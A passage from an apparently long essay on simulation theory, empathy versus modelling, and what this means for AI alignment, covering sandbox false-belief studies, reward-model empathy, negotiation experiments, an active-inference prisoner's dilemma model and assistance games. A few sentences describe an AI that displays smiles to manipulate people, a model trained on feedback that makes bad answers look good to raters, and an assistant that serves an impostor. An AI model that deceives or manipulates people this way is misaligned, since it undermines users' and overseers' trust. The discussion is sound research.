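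Gordon thinks she goes further than Goldman describes, and predicts what the accountant will do by silently acting out his part. She imagines being him, as an actor becomes a character, rather than imagining herself in his position. To find out what he believes, she asks about the world as he sees it, such as whether anyone is looking at small invoices. If the answer that comes to her in the role is "no", she takes that to be his belief.

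### Quarantine and the errors it prevents

On either version of simulation theory, modellers must keep their own states out of the simulation and the pretend states out of their own thinking, because the same machinery processes both. A theory-theorist can treat the accountant's belief as one more fact about him, like his age. A simulator who knows that the bank has flagged the accountant's account, or who would be ashamed to steal, may let that knowledge or shame into the simulation and predict that the accountant will lie low this quarter.

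Goldman turns this weakness into an argument for the theory. People often assume that others know or want what they do, which psychologists call egocentric bias. Business experts, for example, can fail to discount their own knowledge when they predict the earnings forecasts of people who know less. In a 2003 experiment, participants hid an object in a bag without the experimenter's knowledge. The experimenter then asked them to move objects around a grid, giving a rough description of each. When a description fit the hidden object best, participants often reached for the bag, although the experimenter could not have meant that object. Goldman explains such mistakes as failures of quarantine, in which the modeller's own knowledge gets mixed with the pretend inputs.

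*Under influence* (de Vignemont and Mercier, 2013) questions whether only simulation theory can explain the participants' errors. The participants may have picked whatever best matched the words, without thinking about the experimenter's mind. It is also often sensible to assume that other people know what you know, so the errors may come from a useful shortcut.

Their more interesting argument is that a simulator should also make the opposite mistake and take the target's beliefs for its own. They call this altercentric bias. They divide simulation into four steps:

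1. The modeller selects the inputs, such as the target's beliefs and desires.
2. It runs its own mental processes on them off-line.
3. The processes produce a belief, decision or emotion.
4. The modeller attributes this result to the target.

Egocentric errors come from using the wrong inputs at the start. The opposite error can occur at step 3, because the pretend belief produced there is a state of the modeller's own mind. Suppose the investigator simulates the clerk, who thinks that the invented supplier has delivered some paper. The investigator then briefly has the pretend belief that the paper is in the storeroom. She could lose the label that marks this belief as the clerk's and end up thinking that the paper exists. Or she could keep the label, but her decision system could mistakenly use the pretend belief as an input, so that she walks to the storeroom for paper she knows was never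 there.

De Vignemont and Mercier compare losing the label to emotional contagion. They compare the mistaken input to the case of a soldier who thinks a night attack is a bad idea but acts on his officer's belief that it isn't.

The search for such errors found only weak signs of them. In a 2010 study, people pressed a button when they saw a ball behind a screen. They were as quick when only a cartoon smurf expected the ball to be there as when they expected it themselves. In another experiment, people counting the discs on the walls of a room were slower and less accurate when a figure in the room could see a different number. But the extra mistakes appeared only in versions where people sometimes had to answer from the figure's point of view.

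De Vignemont and Mercier also raise an evolutionary objection to simulation theory. If understanding a false belief made people liable to act on it, natural selection should have worked against that way of understanding others. They reply on the theory's behalf that the error is fairly harmless, since it is hard to see how anyone could exploit it; the smurf, for example, gains nothing from a faster button press.

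### The sandbox studies

The main alternative to copying a belief is to represent it as somebody's belief, which psychologists call metarepresentation. The investigator has a belief about the clerk: *the clerk believes that [the paper is in the storeroom]*. She doesn't have to pretend to believe that the paper is there. Ada's calculation has this form too. The brackets act as the quarantine, so on the standard view a false belief inside them should not affect where the investigator looks for paper.

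Samuel, Lurz and colleagues (2025), in *Testing “quarantined” metarepresentational accounts of Theory of Mind*, tested this with a metre-long trough of damp sand. Each session had two volunteers, a participant, whose answers counted, and an "agent". While both watched, the experimenter buried a ping-pong ball. Later the experimenter dug it up and reburied it 50 cm away. On false-belief trials the agent was out of the room during the move and came back thinking the ball was still in the first place. The experimenter then asked the participant, who had seen the move, to mark the sand where the participant thought the ball was.

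On the control trials, the agent watched the ball being moved, left for about ten seconds and came back, so the agent knew where the ball was but had been absent for just as long as on the other trials. The ball had been in two places on the control trials too, so if participants were drawn to the first place merely because they remembered it, they should have been drawn to it equally on both kinds of trial.

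The first study had 34 participants. On false-belief trials, just before the search, the experimenter asked about a coloured rubber glove the agent was wearing. When the question was about the glove's colour, participants' marks were 1.1 cm closer to the first place than on the control trials, and 23 of the 34 showed a shift in that direction. Asking which hand the glove was on should make people imagine the agent's bodily position, but it produced no shift. Samuel and colleagues had expected the reverse, because earlier research suggested that imagining someone's physical viewpoint blends it with your own. In a second study with 34 new participants and no gloves, they found a shift of 1 cm, and 24 participants showed it.

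These shifts are about 1% of the length of the trough, and smaller than the ball. In both studies, participants tended to mark a spot slightly beyond the ball, on the side away from the first place, and the agent's false belief only reduced this overshoot. The statistical support was also weak. The results were 1.3 times as likely with a real effect as without one in the first study, and 2.5 times as likely in the second. Samuel and colleagues wanted a ratio of at least 3.

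The researchers suspected that participants' knowledge of the ball's true location might be masking a larger effect, so in a third study they removed that knowledge and raised the number of participants to 64. The experimenter buried the ball in view of the participant and the agent, drew a curtain and secretly took the ball out. On false-belief trials, the experimenter told both people that the ball had not moved, then told the participant that it had after the agent left. On comparison trials, the experimenter told both people that the ball had moved, so neither knew where it was.

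If the agent's belief had influenced participants' own guesses, they should have guessed closer to the ball's original place when the agent thought it was still there. Their guesses were 31.4 cm from that place on average, against 28.3 cm on the comparison trials. This difference was opposite to the prediction and could easily have been chance. Only 24 of the 64 participants showed the predicted pattern. The data were about three and a half times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which fell short of the threshold of six that Samuel and colleagues had set.

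They conclude that the three studies fit metarepresentation better than simulation, and that the earlier shifts may have been false positives. They also point out two differences in the third study that could matter. Its participants only heard that the ball had moved, so they may have doubted it. They were also guessing, whereas participants in the first two studies were acting on a belief about where the ball was. If a pretend belief interferes by replacing a real one, people with no belief about the location are unlikely to show the effect.

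Even a reliable shift would not have proved that people simulate. The investigator could represent the clerk's belief without adopting it and predict that the clerk will walk to the storeroom, and that predicted movement could interfere with her own. Samuel and colleagues call this belief-representation plus action prediction, and their first two studies can't distinguish it from simulation.

Other recent experiments mostly agree with the third study. Two teams ran sandbox tasks on computers and found that the other person's false belief did not bias participants' own searches, with one exception. After participants had practised a block of trials answering from the other person's point of view, their own searches did shift towards the false belief. Samuel and colleagues think this shift is more likely a habit carried over from the practice than simulation. Whatever the cause, this exception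 is closer to the investigator's situation than the rest of the evidence, because she may spend weeks answering as the accountant would. Chimpanzees also searched for hidden food nearer to the place where another agent wrongly thought it was, and Samuel and colleagues speculate that simulation may be the only way chimpanzees can track beliefs.

These experiments all concern beliefs, and they do not show that an agent's goals leak into the participant. In the sandbox experiment, the participant and the agent both wanted to find the ball, so the participant could not have picked up a goal that only the agent had. To test for that, an experimenter would need an agent with a different goal, such as keeping the ball hidden, and would have to watch what the participant did after the agent left. The belief leaks were also slight and brief, and nobody showed that a participant came away with a false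 belief about the ball.

### The argument from error

Saxe (2005) argues in *Against simulation* that people's mistakes about other minds often lean in one direction, which is evidence against simulation theory. For comparison, many people asked where an inner tube will go when it shoots off the end of a spiral water slide draw a path that keeps curving. Someone testing a scale model of the slide would also make errors, but they would fall on both sides of the right answer. People who all err in the same direction are probably applying a false theory.

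In one experiment, a child and an adult sit in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow beads. Someone moves a bead from the round dish into a bag, keeping it hidden, and only the child learns that it is green. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, children of about four overwhelmingly say red. A child who simulated the adult correctly would say that the adult doesn't know, and one who let their own knowledge into the simulation would say green. Saxe's explanation is that the children use a false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

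Adults make systematic errors too. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, 26 of 40 participants followed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the strongest on the machine. Fourteen psychology students who read a detailed description beforehand expected between 0 and 3% of people to do so. In other cases people are too cynical. When researchers asked husbands and wives how responsible they were for good and bad events in their marriage, spouses claimed equal responsibility for both, but each expected the other to claim more of the good and less of the bad.

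Saxe accepts that simulation theory can explain why people overestimate what others know, since that only requires a wrong input. But she argues that simulation theorists must also explain why the inputs are wrong in these particular ways. If they say that a theory of mind chooses the inputs, she thinks the resulting account is plausible but is a hybrid of theory and simulation.

Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, answer that people simulate a target's reasoning but not its biases. The students who read about Milgram's experiment were calm and had no man in a white coat giving them orders, so their simulation lacked the pressure that made the real participants obey. Similarly, Short and Riggs argue, observers don't expect people to go on believing a test result after learning that the test was bogus, because the observers have no stake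 in the result. They explain the bead experiment differently, by combining simulation with limits on how much young children can process.

Simulation theorists also count one of the errors as evidence for their view. Researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed thought that 60% of other students would agree, while those who refused thought that only 27% would. Simulation theory predicts this gap with almost no extra assumptions, because a simulator starts from its own state.

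The reply works well for Milgram's experiment. It seems less suited to the married couples, because leaving a bias out of a simulation doesn't explain why people predict a bias that their spouses don't have. Accepting the reply also means accepting that the copy is incomplete. If the investigator is calm when she simulates a frightened man, she may badly underestimate the risks he will take, and would do better to use a piece of theory by remembering how frightened embezzlers have behaved.

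The case for simulation is stronger for emotions than for beliefs. The left anterior insula, a brain region, responds both when people smell something foul and when they watch someone else look disgusted. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, accepts that such shared mechanisms can produce a matching state in an observer, but denies there is any evidence that people use this state to work out what the other person is feeling. Later work on Huntington's disease suggests that they sometimes do. The disease damages the shared mechanism for disgust, and patients who have trouble feeling disgust also have trouble recognising it in faces, although they still know what disgust is and can recognise it from other visual clues. Most researchers now think that people use both simulation and theory, but they disagree about how much each contributes.

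### Targets unlike the modeller

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that if he pretended to be a suspension bridge and wondered what he would do in a high wind, the answer would depend entirely on his knowledge of physics. He asked why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that people resemble one another in ways they don't resemble bridges, so a person can use their own mind as a model of someone else's without a theory of how minds work.

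The reply implies that simulation gets worse as the target gets less like the modeller. Heal limits simulation to steps that make rational sense. You can simulate a friend's decision to call a restaurant if you know that the friend wants sushi and believes that the restaurant delivers it. To predict how a drug will affect the friend, you need to know what the drug does. The investigator is enough like the accountant to reproduce his planning, but his lack of shame is harder to reproduce because she has to suppress her own shame. Simulation theorists hold that people start by assuming that the target is like them and then adjust, which takes effort. An honest person who adjusts too little will expect too much honesty from others.

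A chatbot may be an even harder target. Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, considers three accounts of empathy, on which it means sharing a target's emotions, valuing what it values as it does, or grasping its beliefs. To take the perspective of Sarah, an environmental activist deciding whether to leave her coastal town for law school, you have to set aside your own views about education and see what the town means to her. Currie argues that we cannot empathise with ChatGPT because it has no emotions, no values or interests of its own, and no real beliefs, and so has no point of view to take up.

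Some of Currie's evidence comes from reasoning failures in older models and is now out of date. The claim that ChatGPT has no feelings or interests doesn't depend on how well it reasons, but the claim that it has no beliefs is open to dispute. Currie argues that a system that tracks which words occur together has no attitude towards whether a sentence is true. Someone who attributes beliefs based on behaviour, as Ward et al. do in their definition of deception, could disagree.

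Even if Currie's argument rules out empathy, it still allows prediction. A user who has seen a chatbot apologise whenever anyone challenges it can predict the next apology without imagining what it is like to be the chatbot. The user is applying a rule of thumb learned from watching, which is theory-theory in its simplest form. Someone who tries to simulate the chatbot instead will start from their own states, as people do with any target, and may credit it with embarrassment because they would be embarrassed. An AI that models people has the same problem in reverse, although the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that it could run a separate model of a human mind instead of using its own.

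## Does modelling an agent make one care about what it cares about?

Yudkowsky argues in *Sympathetic Minds* that a mind can understand people without caring about them. He distinguishes empathy from sympathy, which usually occur together in people. Empathy, in his sense, is a way of predicting others. Nobody could work out how a brain behaves from scratch, the way physicists worked out gravity, so a person predicts others by putting her own brain into a similar state and seeing what follows. This is a strong form of simulation theory. With sympathy, she also hurts when the other person hurts and smiles when they smile. The investigator may need empathy to predict the accountant's next invoice, but only sympathy would give her a reason to spare him.

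Yudkowsky thinks humans both mirror other minds and sympathise with them because evolution could easily add sympathy to mirroring. Animals that help their children and allies tend to leave more descendants. The machinery for mirroring already existed, and making an animal feel what its relatives felt was simpler than giving it a concept of what each of them wanted. He suspects that human sympathy is on by default, though people can switch it off for enemies.

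An AI would have less reason to work like this. A brain can't quickly rewire itself, but a computer can set up a separate model of a person, perhaps running quite different algorithms, without changing its own goals. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that wants only to make paperclips but depends on people to get them. It predicts how they will react, and may display a smile because smiling makes them more helpful.

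A mind could in principle predict people without caring about them, but it is an open question whether the minds people build will be like this. The paperclip machine is an expected-utility maximiser, a program that calculates how well each possible action would serve a fixed goal and takes the best one. Yudkowsky himself remarks that happiness belongs to a different design, reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things and repeats what brings reward. Animals learn this way, and so, in part, do current AI systems.

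### Rewards that spill over

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that minds of this second kind tend to care about others without anyone designing them to. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023) starts from a problem that every such mind has. Only a few things, such as food and pain, reward or punish a brain directly, but the brain has to choose among situations it has never been in. So it learns a reward model, which predicts how rewarding a situation will be from the brain's representation of it.

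The representation comes from a world model, which the brain learns by predicting its sensory input. Millidge argues that an efficient world model represents "I am eating chocolate" and "she is eating chocolate" similarly. A mind that kept them entirely separate would have to store every concept twice, once for itself and once for others, and would need at least twice as much data to learn them.

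Suppose a child's reward model adds two numbers, one for "somebody is eating chocolate" and one for "it is me", and that eating chocolate gives the child a reward of 1. If the child has only ever eaten it alone, it can't tell which of the two features matters. A simple learning rule that starts both numbers at zero and adjusts them equally will set each to 0.5. When the child first sees someone else eating chocolate, only the first feature is present, so the model predicts a reward of 0.5. The child finds the sight mildly pleasant, even though it is only rewarded for eating chocolate itself.

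Millidge calls this proto-empathy. He expects it to be stronger towards those who resemble the observer, because the representations are closer, and notes that people empathise more with their own group and with more closely related species. He also expects it in nearly all mammals. Rats become more sensitive to pain when they see another rat receive shocks, and will refuse to pull a lever for food if it shocks another rat. These findings fit his theory, but they also fit the idea that evolution selected for sympathy directly, since animals usually gain more by helping relatives and allies than strangers.

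Millidge agrees with Yudkowsky that any sufficiently powerful world model will learn to represent other minds, because this improves its predictions, and that doing so involves no concern for them. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, could simulate you perfectly and use the simulation only to exploit you. Millidge thinks caring comes from a learnt reward model that doesn't fully distinguish others from the self. He attributes psychopathy to a fault in this reward model, and notes that psychopaths also tend to learn poorly from punishment.

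If Millidge is right, an AI that learns its rewards and gets most of its concepts from human writing might come to care about people to some degree. He suggests that engineers could help by editing the AI's representations of people to be closer to its representation of itself. Researchers have since tried a related idea, self-other overlap training, on language models.

The same spillover would be less welcome in someone modelling a liar. When the investigator thought of the accountant getting paid, she would feel a little of the pleasure of getting paid herself. One commenter on Millidge's essay doubted that the spillover would take this form. The commenter argued that if you learn that somebody likes chocolate, you probably come to think "chocolate would be good for me too", which leads to conflict when there is only so much chocolate. The investigator would then come to want the money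 for herself, as she did when she split her expense claims, and so adopt the accountant's aim without caring about the accountant.

### Tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, thinks modelling an agent does make one care about what it cares about, but that the effect doesn't last. He compares tofu with feta, which look alike. Adults who have tasted both have formed separate opinions of them, so they don't like feta just because they like tofu. "Me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu" also share many features, but the first leaves me full and the second leaves me hungry. A world model that confused the two would make bad predictions, so it must represent them differently enough for the reward model to tell them apart.

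The chocolate calculation shows how the reward model learns to do this. Each time the child watches someone else eat, the model predicts 0.5 and the child gets nothing, so the learning rule lowers the number for "somebody is eating chocolate". When the child next eats some, the prediction is too low, so the rule raises both numbers. After enough of both experiences, the first number settles at 0 and the second at 1. The child still understands what the other person is eating, but no longer expects to enjoy it.

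Byrnes concedes that a baby who likes hugs may briefly feel good when someone else gets one, before learning corrects the mistake. He also concedes that some overlap between how people represent themselves and others is permanent, because thinking about Ahmed eating tofu and eating it yourself both use the concept of tofu. He accepts that people simulate others by default and that this overlap may be an ingredient in human social instincts. But he thinks that simulating someone can accompany any motive or none. For example, a torturer may be very good at imagining what her victim feels.

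### Why adults still care

Most adults feel something when good or bad things happen to other people, which we wouldn't expect if learning removes the spillover. Commenters on both essays mainly debated how to explain this.

Jan Kulveit suggested that the feelings come from simulation and not from a confused reward model. On his account, the way to predict a person that takes the least computation is to run their thinking on your own brain, and this activates some of the same machinery for goals and bodily feelings. Byrnes answered that people can use only part of an analogy. For example, someone who works out how to pick up feta by remembering how they pick up tofu doesn't start to like the taste of feta.

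Another commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* described a better test case for modelling an opponent. When they turn a losing strategy game around at the last moment, vividly imagining their opponent's dismay makes them smile. "I feel a reaction to that simulation", they write, and they doubt that a more accurate simulation would change the reaction.

*My Empathy Is Rarely Kind* (2025) is a first-person account of something similar. Its author says he usually feels disgust or disappointment when he imagines himself in other people's place. He had enjoyed working with his teammates on a machine-learning project at college until he imagined being in their position and realised that, unlike them, he would have studied the subject beforehand. Some readers replied that he had put himself, with his own standards, into his teammates' situation and left out their psychology. If so, he failed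 to quarantine his own standards, which is the kind of failure that produces egocentric errors. These self-reports can't show what is typical, but they do show that an observer's feelings about a simulated person can differ from the person's own.

Other commenters thought that ordinary learning could keep people kind, because people usually benefit from being nice to others, especially as children, when they depend on them. Byrnes replied that people drop habits when their circumstances change, so someone who is kind only for the benefits will turn on others when the benefits stop. For example, the law stopped him from driving throughout his childhood, and he started as soon as he was old enough.

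The psychologist Cecilia Heyes also gives learning the main role, though she is explaining shared feeling, not kindness. In *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), she argues that people learn by association to feel what others feel, for example when a parent smiles back at a happy baby. This suggests that spillover doesn't have to disappear. If the people in the chocolate example always shared half of theirs with the child, seeing someone else with chocolate would predict a reward of 0.5, and the learning rule would leave both numbers unchanged. How much spillover survives therefore depends on what usually happens to the learner when others do well. The investigator gains nothing when the accountant does well, so experience should teach her not to enjoy it.

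Millidge and Byrnes also argued directly about reactions that persist. Byrnes still winces when he sees someone punched in the stomach. He thinks it may be useful for the brain to learn slowly in such cases. If a flash in the corner of your eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, it is worth tensing all fifty times to be ready for the one blow. Millidge replied that people do lose such reactions with repeated exposure. Where they don't, he suspects that another part of the brain checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and turns the signal into shared happiness or pleasure at their misfortune.

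By this point the two nearly agreed. Both thought that something besides ordinary learning must protect human sympathy. Millidge accepted that strong optimisation would probably remove the basic effect in an AI, and he defended the effect only as a starting point for further training. If they are right, a developer can't count on an AI coming to care about people just because it models them well.

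Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, proposes that the protection might be an innate circuit that rewards people when a friend seems happy and punishes them when a friend seems to suffer, and does the reverse for enemies. The circuit responds even when the friend is out of view, which he compares to a fear of spiders. If the brain punished you only while a spider was visible, you could escape the punishment by closing your eyes, so the punishment has to respond to the belief that a spider is nearby. Likewise, believing that a friend is miserable hurts. It keeps hurting however often you think about it, because the punishment is real and there is no mistaken prediction for learning to correct.

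On this account, the investigator's feelings about the accountant depend mostly on whether she sees him as a friend or an enemy, and only a little on how well she models him. A liar could exploit a circuit like this. Byrnes notes that if you care about someone's wellbeing, they can influence you through the emotions they show, and a good actor can show emotions they don't have. The accountant's tears in an interview could make her more sympathetic whether or not he is really upset. Sympathy also gives her a motive to stop paying attention, because the easiest way to escape someone's distress is to think about something else, and that would make her a worse investigator.

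### Negotiators who think and negotiators who feel

Negotiation experiments provide some evidence, because negotiators do better if they understand their opponents but worse if they give too much away. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) compared perspective-taking with empathy among MBA students negotiating in pairs. The paper defines perspective-taking as considering the world from someone else's viewpoint, and empathy as connecting with that person emotionally.

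In the first study, 70 students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they couldn't agree on price alone. But the buyer needed managers and the seller needed a job after a long sailing trip, so they could agree on a lower price with a job included. Of the 35 pairs, 24 found a deal like this. Pairs who scored higher on a perspective-taking questionnaire were more likely to succeed, though the result was only just statistically significant. Empathy scores did not reliably predict success or failure.

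In the second study, 152 students did the same exercise. The researchers asked some buyers to try to understand what the seller was thinking and what their interests were, others to try to understand what the seller was feeling, and the rest, the control group, to focus on their own role. Pairs reached a deal 76% of the time when the buyer focused on the seller's thoughts, 54% when the buyer focused on the seller's feelings, and 39% in the control group. The difference between 76% and 39% was significant, but the one between 76% and 54% could have been chance. Sellers were most satisfied with how they were treated when the buyer had focused on their feelings, with an average rating of 6.3 out of 7, compared with 5.7 when the buyer had focused on their thoughts and 5.0 in the control group.

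In the third study, 146 students negotiated a job offer. A recruiter and a candidate had to settle eight issues, each worth points to both of them. By making trades, they could earn up to 13,200 points in total. For example, the candidate cared more about the bonus and the recruiter cared more about limiting holiday, so both did better if the candidate got a large bonus and few days off. This time the recruiters received the instructions.

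| Recruiter's instruction | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total | Pairs reaching the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on your own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| Imagine how the candidate feels | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
| Imagine what the candidate thinks | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

Compared with the control group, recruiters who imagined the candidate's thoughts earned 705 more points and their candidates 484 more. When recruiters imagined the candidate's feelings, the candidates earned 1,173 more points and the recruiters 423 fewer, although the recruiters' loss could have been due to chance.

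So these recruiters could model what an opponent wanted, and help the opponent get some of it, without giving up any of their own points. The other group's results look like the effects of concern, but Galinsky and colleagues did not measure whether those recruiters had come to care about the candidate. The instructions asked them only to imagine the candidate's situation and how it would feel.

Empathy can also improve predictions. *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart* (Gilin, Maddux and colleagues, 2013; described in the Program on Negotiation's *Perspective Taking and Empathy in Business Negotiations*) reports tests of perspective-taking and empathy in several competitive tasks. In a simulated arms race, students who were good at perspective-taking earned more and reached more peaceful outcomes than the more empathetic students, who seemed to have trouble predicting their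 opponents' moves. In two other experiments, students met in groups of three, then each secretly chose one of the others as a partner. They could compete for a cash prize only if the person they chose had also chosen them, so they had to judge how much someone liked them. Students who were empathetic, or whom the researchers had encouraged to empathise, made more matches. An investigator who refuses to feel anything for the accountant may therefore miss some evidence, such as how close he is to confessing.

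### A number for caring

The instructions in these experiments may have changed both what people understood and how much they cared. A simulation can vary the two separately. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built artificial agents in which one component predicts a partner's next move and a separate weight, λ (lambda), sets how much the partner's outcomes count.

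The agents play the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent scores each possible action a like this:

G_social(a) = (1 − λ) × G_self(a) + λ × G_other(a)

G_self and G_other are the agent's and its partner's expected payoffs with the sign reversed, given the agent's prediction of what the partner will do. Lower scores are better, and the agent chooses between its actions with a softmax, so it usually takes the better one. At λ = 0 it considers only its own payoff, and at λ = 1 only its partner's. The agent bases its predictions on what it learns from past rounds about the partner's inclination to cooperate, how much the partner reciprocates, how consistently the partner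 acts and how much weight the partner seems to give to others.

Albarracin and colleagues compared three kinds of agent over 100 rounds, repeating each pairing 25 times. Pairs of purely selfish agents that didn't learn about each other never both cooperated. Adding the learning component while keeping λ at 0 made almost no difference. These pairs also never both cooperated, and both agents defected in 96% of rounds. With the learning component and λ = 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds.

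The result at λ = 0 follows from the rules of the game. These agents looked only one round ahead, and in a single round a selfish player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, so no prediction could have given them a reason to cooperate. Albarracin and colleagues say that any design that separates prediction from valuation should behave the same way. The simulation shows that prediction and valuation can work independently in an agent built with separate parts for each. It doesn't show whether they do in a brain, or in a neural network that learned everything at once, because the researchers set λ by hand.

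Better prediction did increase cooperation between agents that already cared somewhat. When both had λ = 0.4, learning about each other raised mutual cooperation from 28.5% to 53% of rounds. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, an agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when it considered only the current round. When it looked two rounds ahead, it could predict that cooperating now would lead tit-for-tat to cooperate later, so it cooperated 95% of the time and its average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. Its λ had not changed, so you can't tell how much an agent cares from its cooperation rate alone.

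Counting defections is no better. Albarracin and colleagues also tested agents with a negative weight, which valued their partner's losses. Both agents defected in every round when the pair was spiteful in this way, and in 99.9% of rounds when the pair was purely selfish.

### Cooperating with a known defector

Caring agents did badly against partners that didn't care about them. An agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with selfish partners that kept defecting, and earned 4.99 points a round less than they did, when the largest possible gap was 5. In another test, Albarracin and colleagues matched the agent with a partner that always defects. The agent learned to predict defection almost perfectly, but this didn't protect it, because it kept cooperating and earned nothing while its partner earned 5 points every round.

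You can work out from the payoffs how much concern this takes. Let p be the agent's estimate of the chance that its partner will cooperate. If the agent cooperates, it expects 3p points for itself and 3p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 2p, for its partner. If it defects, it expects 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, for itself and 1 − p for its partner. Cooperating scores better when

(1 − λ) × 3p + λ × (5 − 2p) > (1 − λ) × (1 + 4p) + λ × (1 − p)

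which simplifies to λ > (1 + p) ÷ 5. Albarracin and colleagues print the same threshold in the part of their model that describes the partner.

An agent with λ = 0.3 that is certain its partner will defect has p = 0, so its threshold is 0.2. Cooperating gives it nothing and its partner 5 points, which scores 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Defecting gives each of them 1 point, which scores 1. The agent therefore usually cooperates. With β = 4, a setting the researchers often use, the softmax formula makes it cooperate about 88% of the time. This case is derived from the paper's equations, whereas the λ = 0.6 case is a result reported in the paper.

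The same agent will usually defect against a partner it is certain will cooperate. In that case p = 1 and the threshold is 0.4. Cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the agent cooperates only about 12% of the time. It is more willing to cooperate when the partner defects because cooperating then sacrifices less of its own payoff.

| Partner's move | What cooperating costs the agent | What it gives the partner | Cooperates when λ exceeds |
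|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Cooperate | 2 | 3 | 0.4 |

An agent like this rewards its exploiters more readily than its cooperative partners, because the formula includes only the points, not the partner's past behaviour.

Galinsky and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Batson and Ahmad in which people who felt empathy for their opponent in a prisoner's dilemma tended to cooperate even when they knew the opponent had already defected.

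How much concern for a deceiver is dangerous depends on the game. Ada and the strategic deceiver were playing for a £100 prize, which the deceiver wanted her to lose. Suppose the deceiver loses a pound for every pound she wins. If she gives the deceiver's outcomes a weight of λ and her own a weight of 1 − λ, winning £W is worth (1 − 2λ) × W to her. With λ = 0.3 she would still try to win, because the prize matters more to her than the deceiver's loss. With λ above 0.5 she would knowingly choose the wrong box, giving the deceiver what it wanted.

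The formula counts the partner's payoff, which is whatever the partner wants, but a person can also care about how well someone's life goes. The investigator does this when she hopes that the accountant gets treatment for his gambling, which she judges would be good for him. This kind of concern risks overriding what the other person wants, even when that is reasonable. Byrnes gives the example of slipping antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes.

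Another remedy is to make λ depend on how the partner behaves, so that the agent stops caring about a partner that exploits it. Albarracin and colleagues suggest this but haven't implemented it, and humans may do it with the friend-or-enemy switch that Byrnes and Millidge describe. But the agent's concern would then depend on its predictions, so a deceiver could gain it by seeming to care. The strategic informant was honest in every £1 round, and an agent that set its λ from those rounds would have trusted it when the £100 came up.

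### Machines that adopt a goal on purpose

Some researchers want to build machines that take on another agent's goals. They study this with assistance games, in which a person and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward. In the usual definition, given in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the reward depends on a quantity θ (theta) that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ at first, so the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

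Suppose a company uses such a system to pay its bills, and θ describes which suppliers the finance director wants to pay first. If she pays the paper supplier before the landlord, the system raises the probability that she cares most about keeping the office running. It infers this preference by inverse planning, as the observer did for Alice, but then acts on it. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma simulation, the system has λ = 1 towards her and some uncertainty about her payoffs.

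One reason for wanting this is that, according to *AssistanceZero* (2025), assistance games could remove incentives for deception that exist in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main method for training AI assistants. That method rewards answers that human raters approve of, so a model may gain by making a bad answer look good. In an assistance game, the reward depends on whether the person gets what they want, so the machine gains nothing by fooling them about it.

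Although the game protects the person from a deceptive machine, a person can still deceive the machine. Suppose that the accountant gets hold of the finance director's password and starts sending instructions in her name. The system correctly infers from his actions that the user wants certain small suppliers paid without delay, and pays them. A cleverer system would help him more efficiently. This follows from the game's definition, not from an experiment. The standard definition has only one human player, whose goal the robot shares, so the robot's hypotheses don't include an impostor, just as Ben could not suspect a strategic deceiver because he had never thought of one.

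Designers could add the impostor to the list. The system would then have to work out both who is giving the instructions and what the finance director wants. Suppose that paying a £4,900 invoice today instead of tomorrow gains the company £50 if the instruction is really hers, but loses it £4,900 if the instruction is the accountant's. The system should pay immediately only if the chance of an impostor is below about 1%, and otherwise ring her first. An impostor who copies her habits on small payments would give the system no evidence against him, just as Ada learned nothing from the £1 tips, so the size of the payment should matter as much as his record.

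With the impostor on its list, the system would model the accountant as well as the director. It might work out that the accountant wants money, prefers the last week of the quarter and keeps each invoice below the auditors' limit. It could use this to predict him, but its own goal would stay the same as long as its reward depended on the director's θ and not on that of whoever was typing.

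## Do language models keep other agents' beliefs and goals apart from their own?

The designers of the bill-paying system can keep its predictions about the accountant apart from its goal by writing them as separate components. Developers of language models don't set aside a component for other people's beliefs, so any separation between a character's view and the model's own has to emerge during training. Researchers have found this separation in beliefs, which they have mostly focused on. They know much less about goals, and in the most direct test so far, the models often mixed up whose goal was whose.

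### Reading two points of view from one network

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) studied two chatbots, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, using stories about people with partial knowledge. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, which Noor sees in only one of two versions. After each story the researchers added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded the network's activations at the end of the statement. They labelled each statement twice, once for whether it was true in the story and once for whether Noor would believe it. The two labels differ only when Noor doesn't see the swap.

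The activations came from attention heads, the components that fetch information from earlier words. For each head, Zhu and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict Noor's belief. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the head's activations and converts it into a probability. Training fits the weights to the labels on some of the stories. If the probe then does well on other stories, a simple formula can extract the information from the head's activations.

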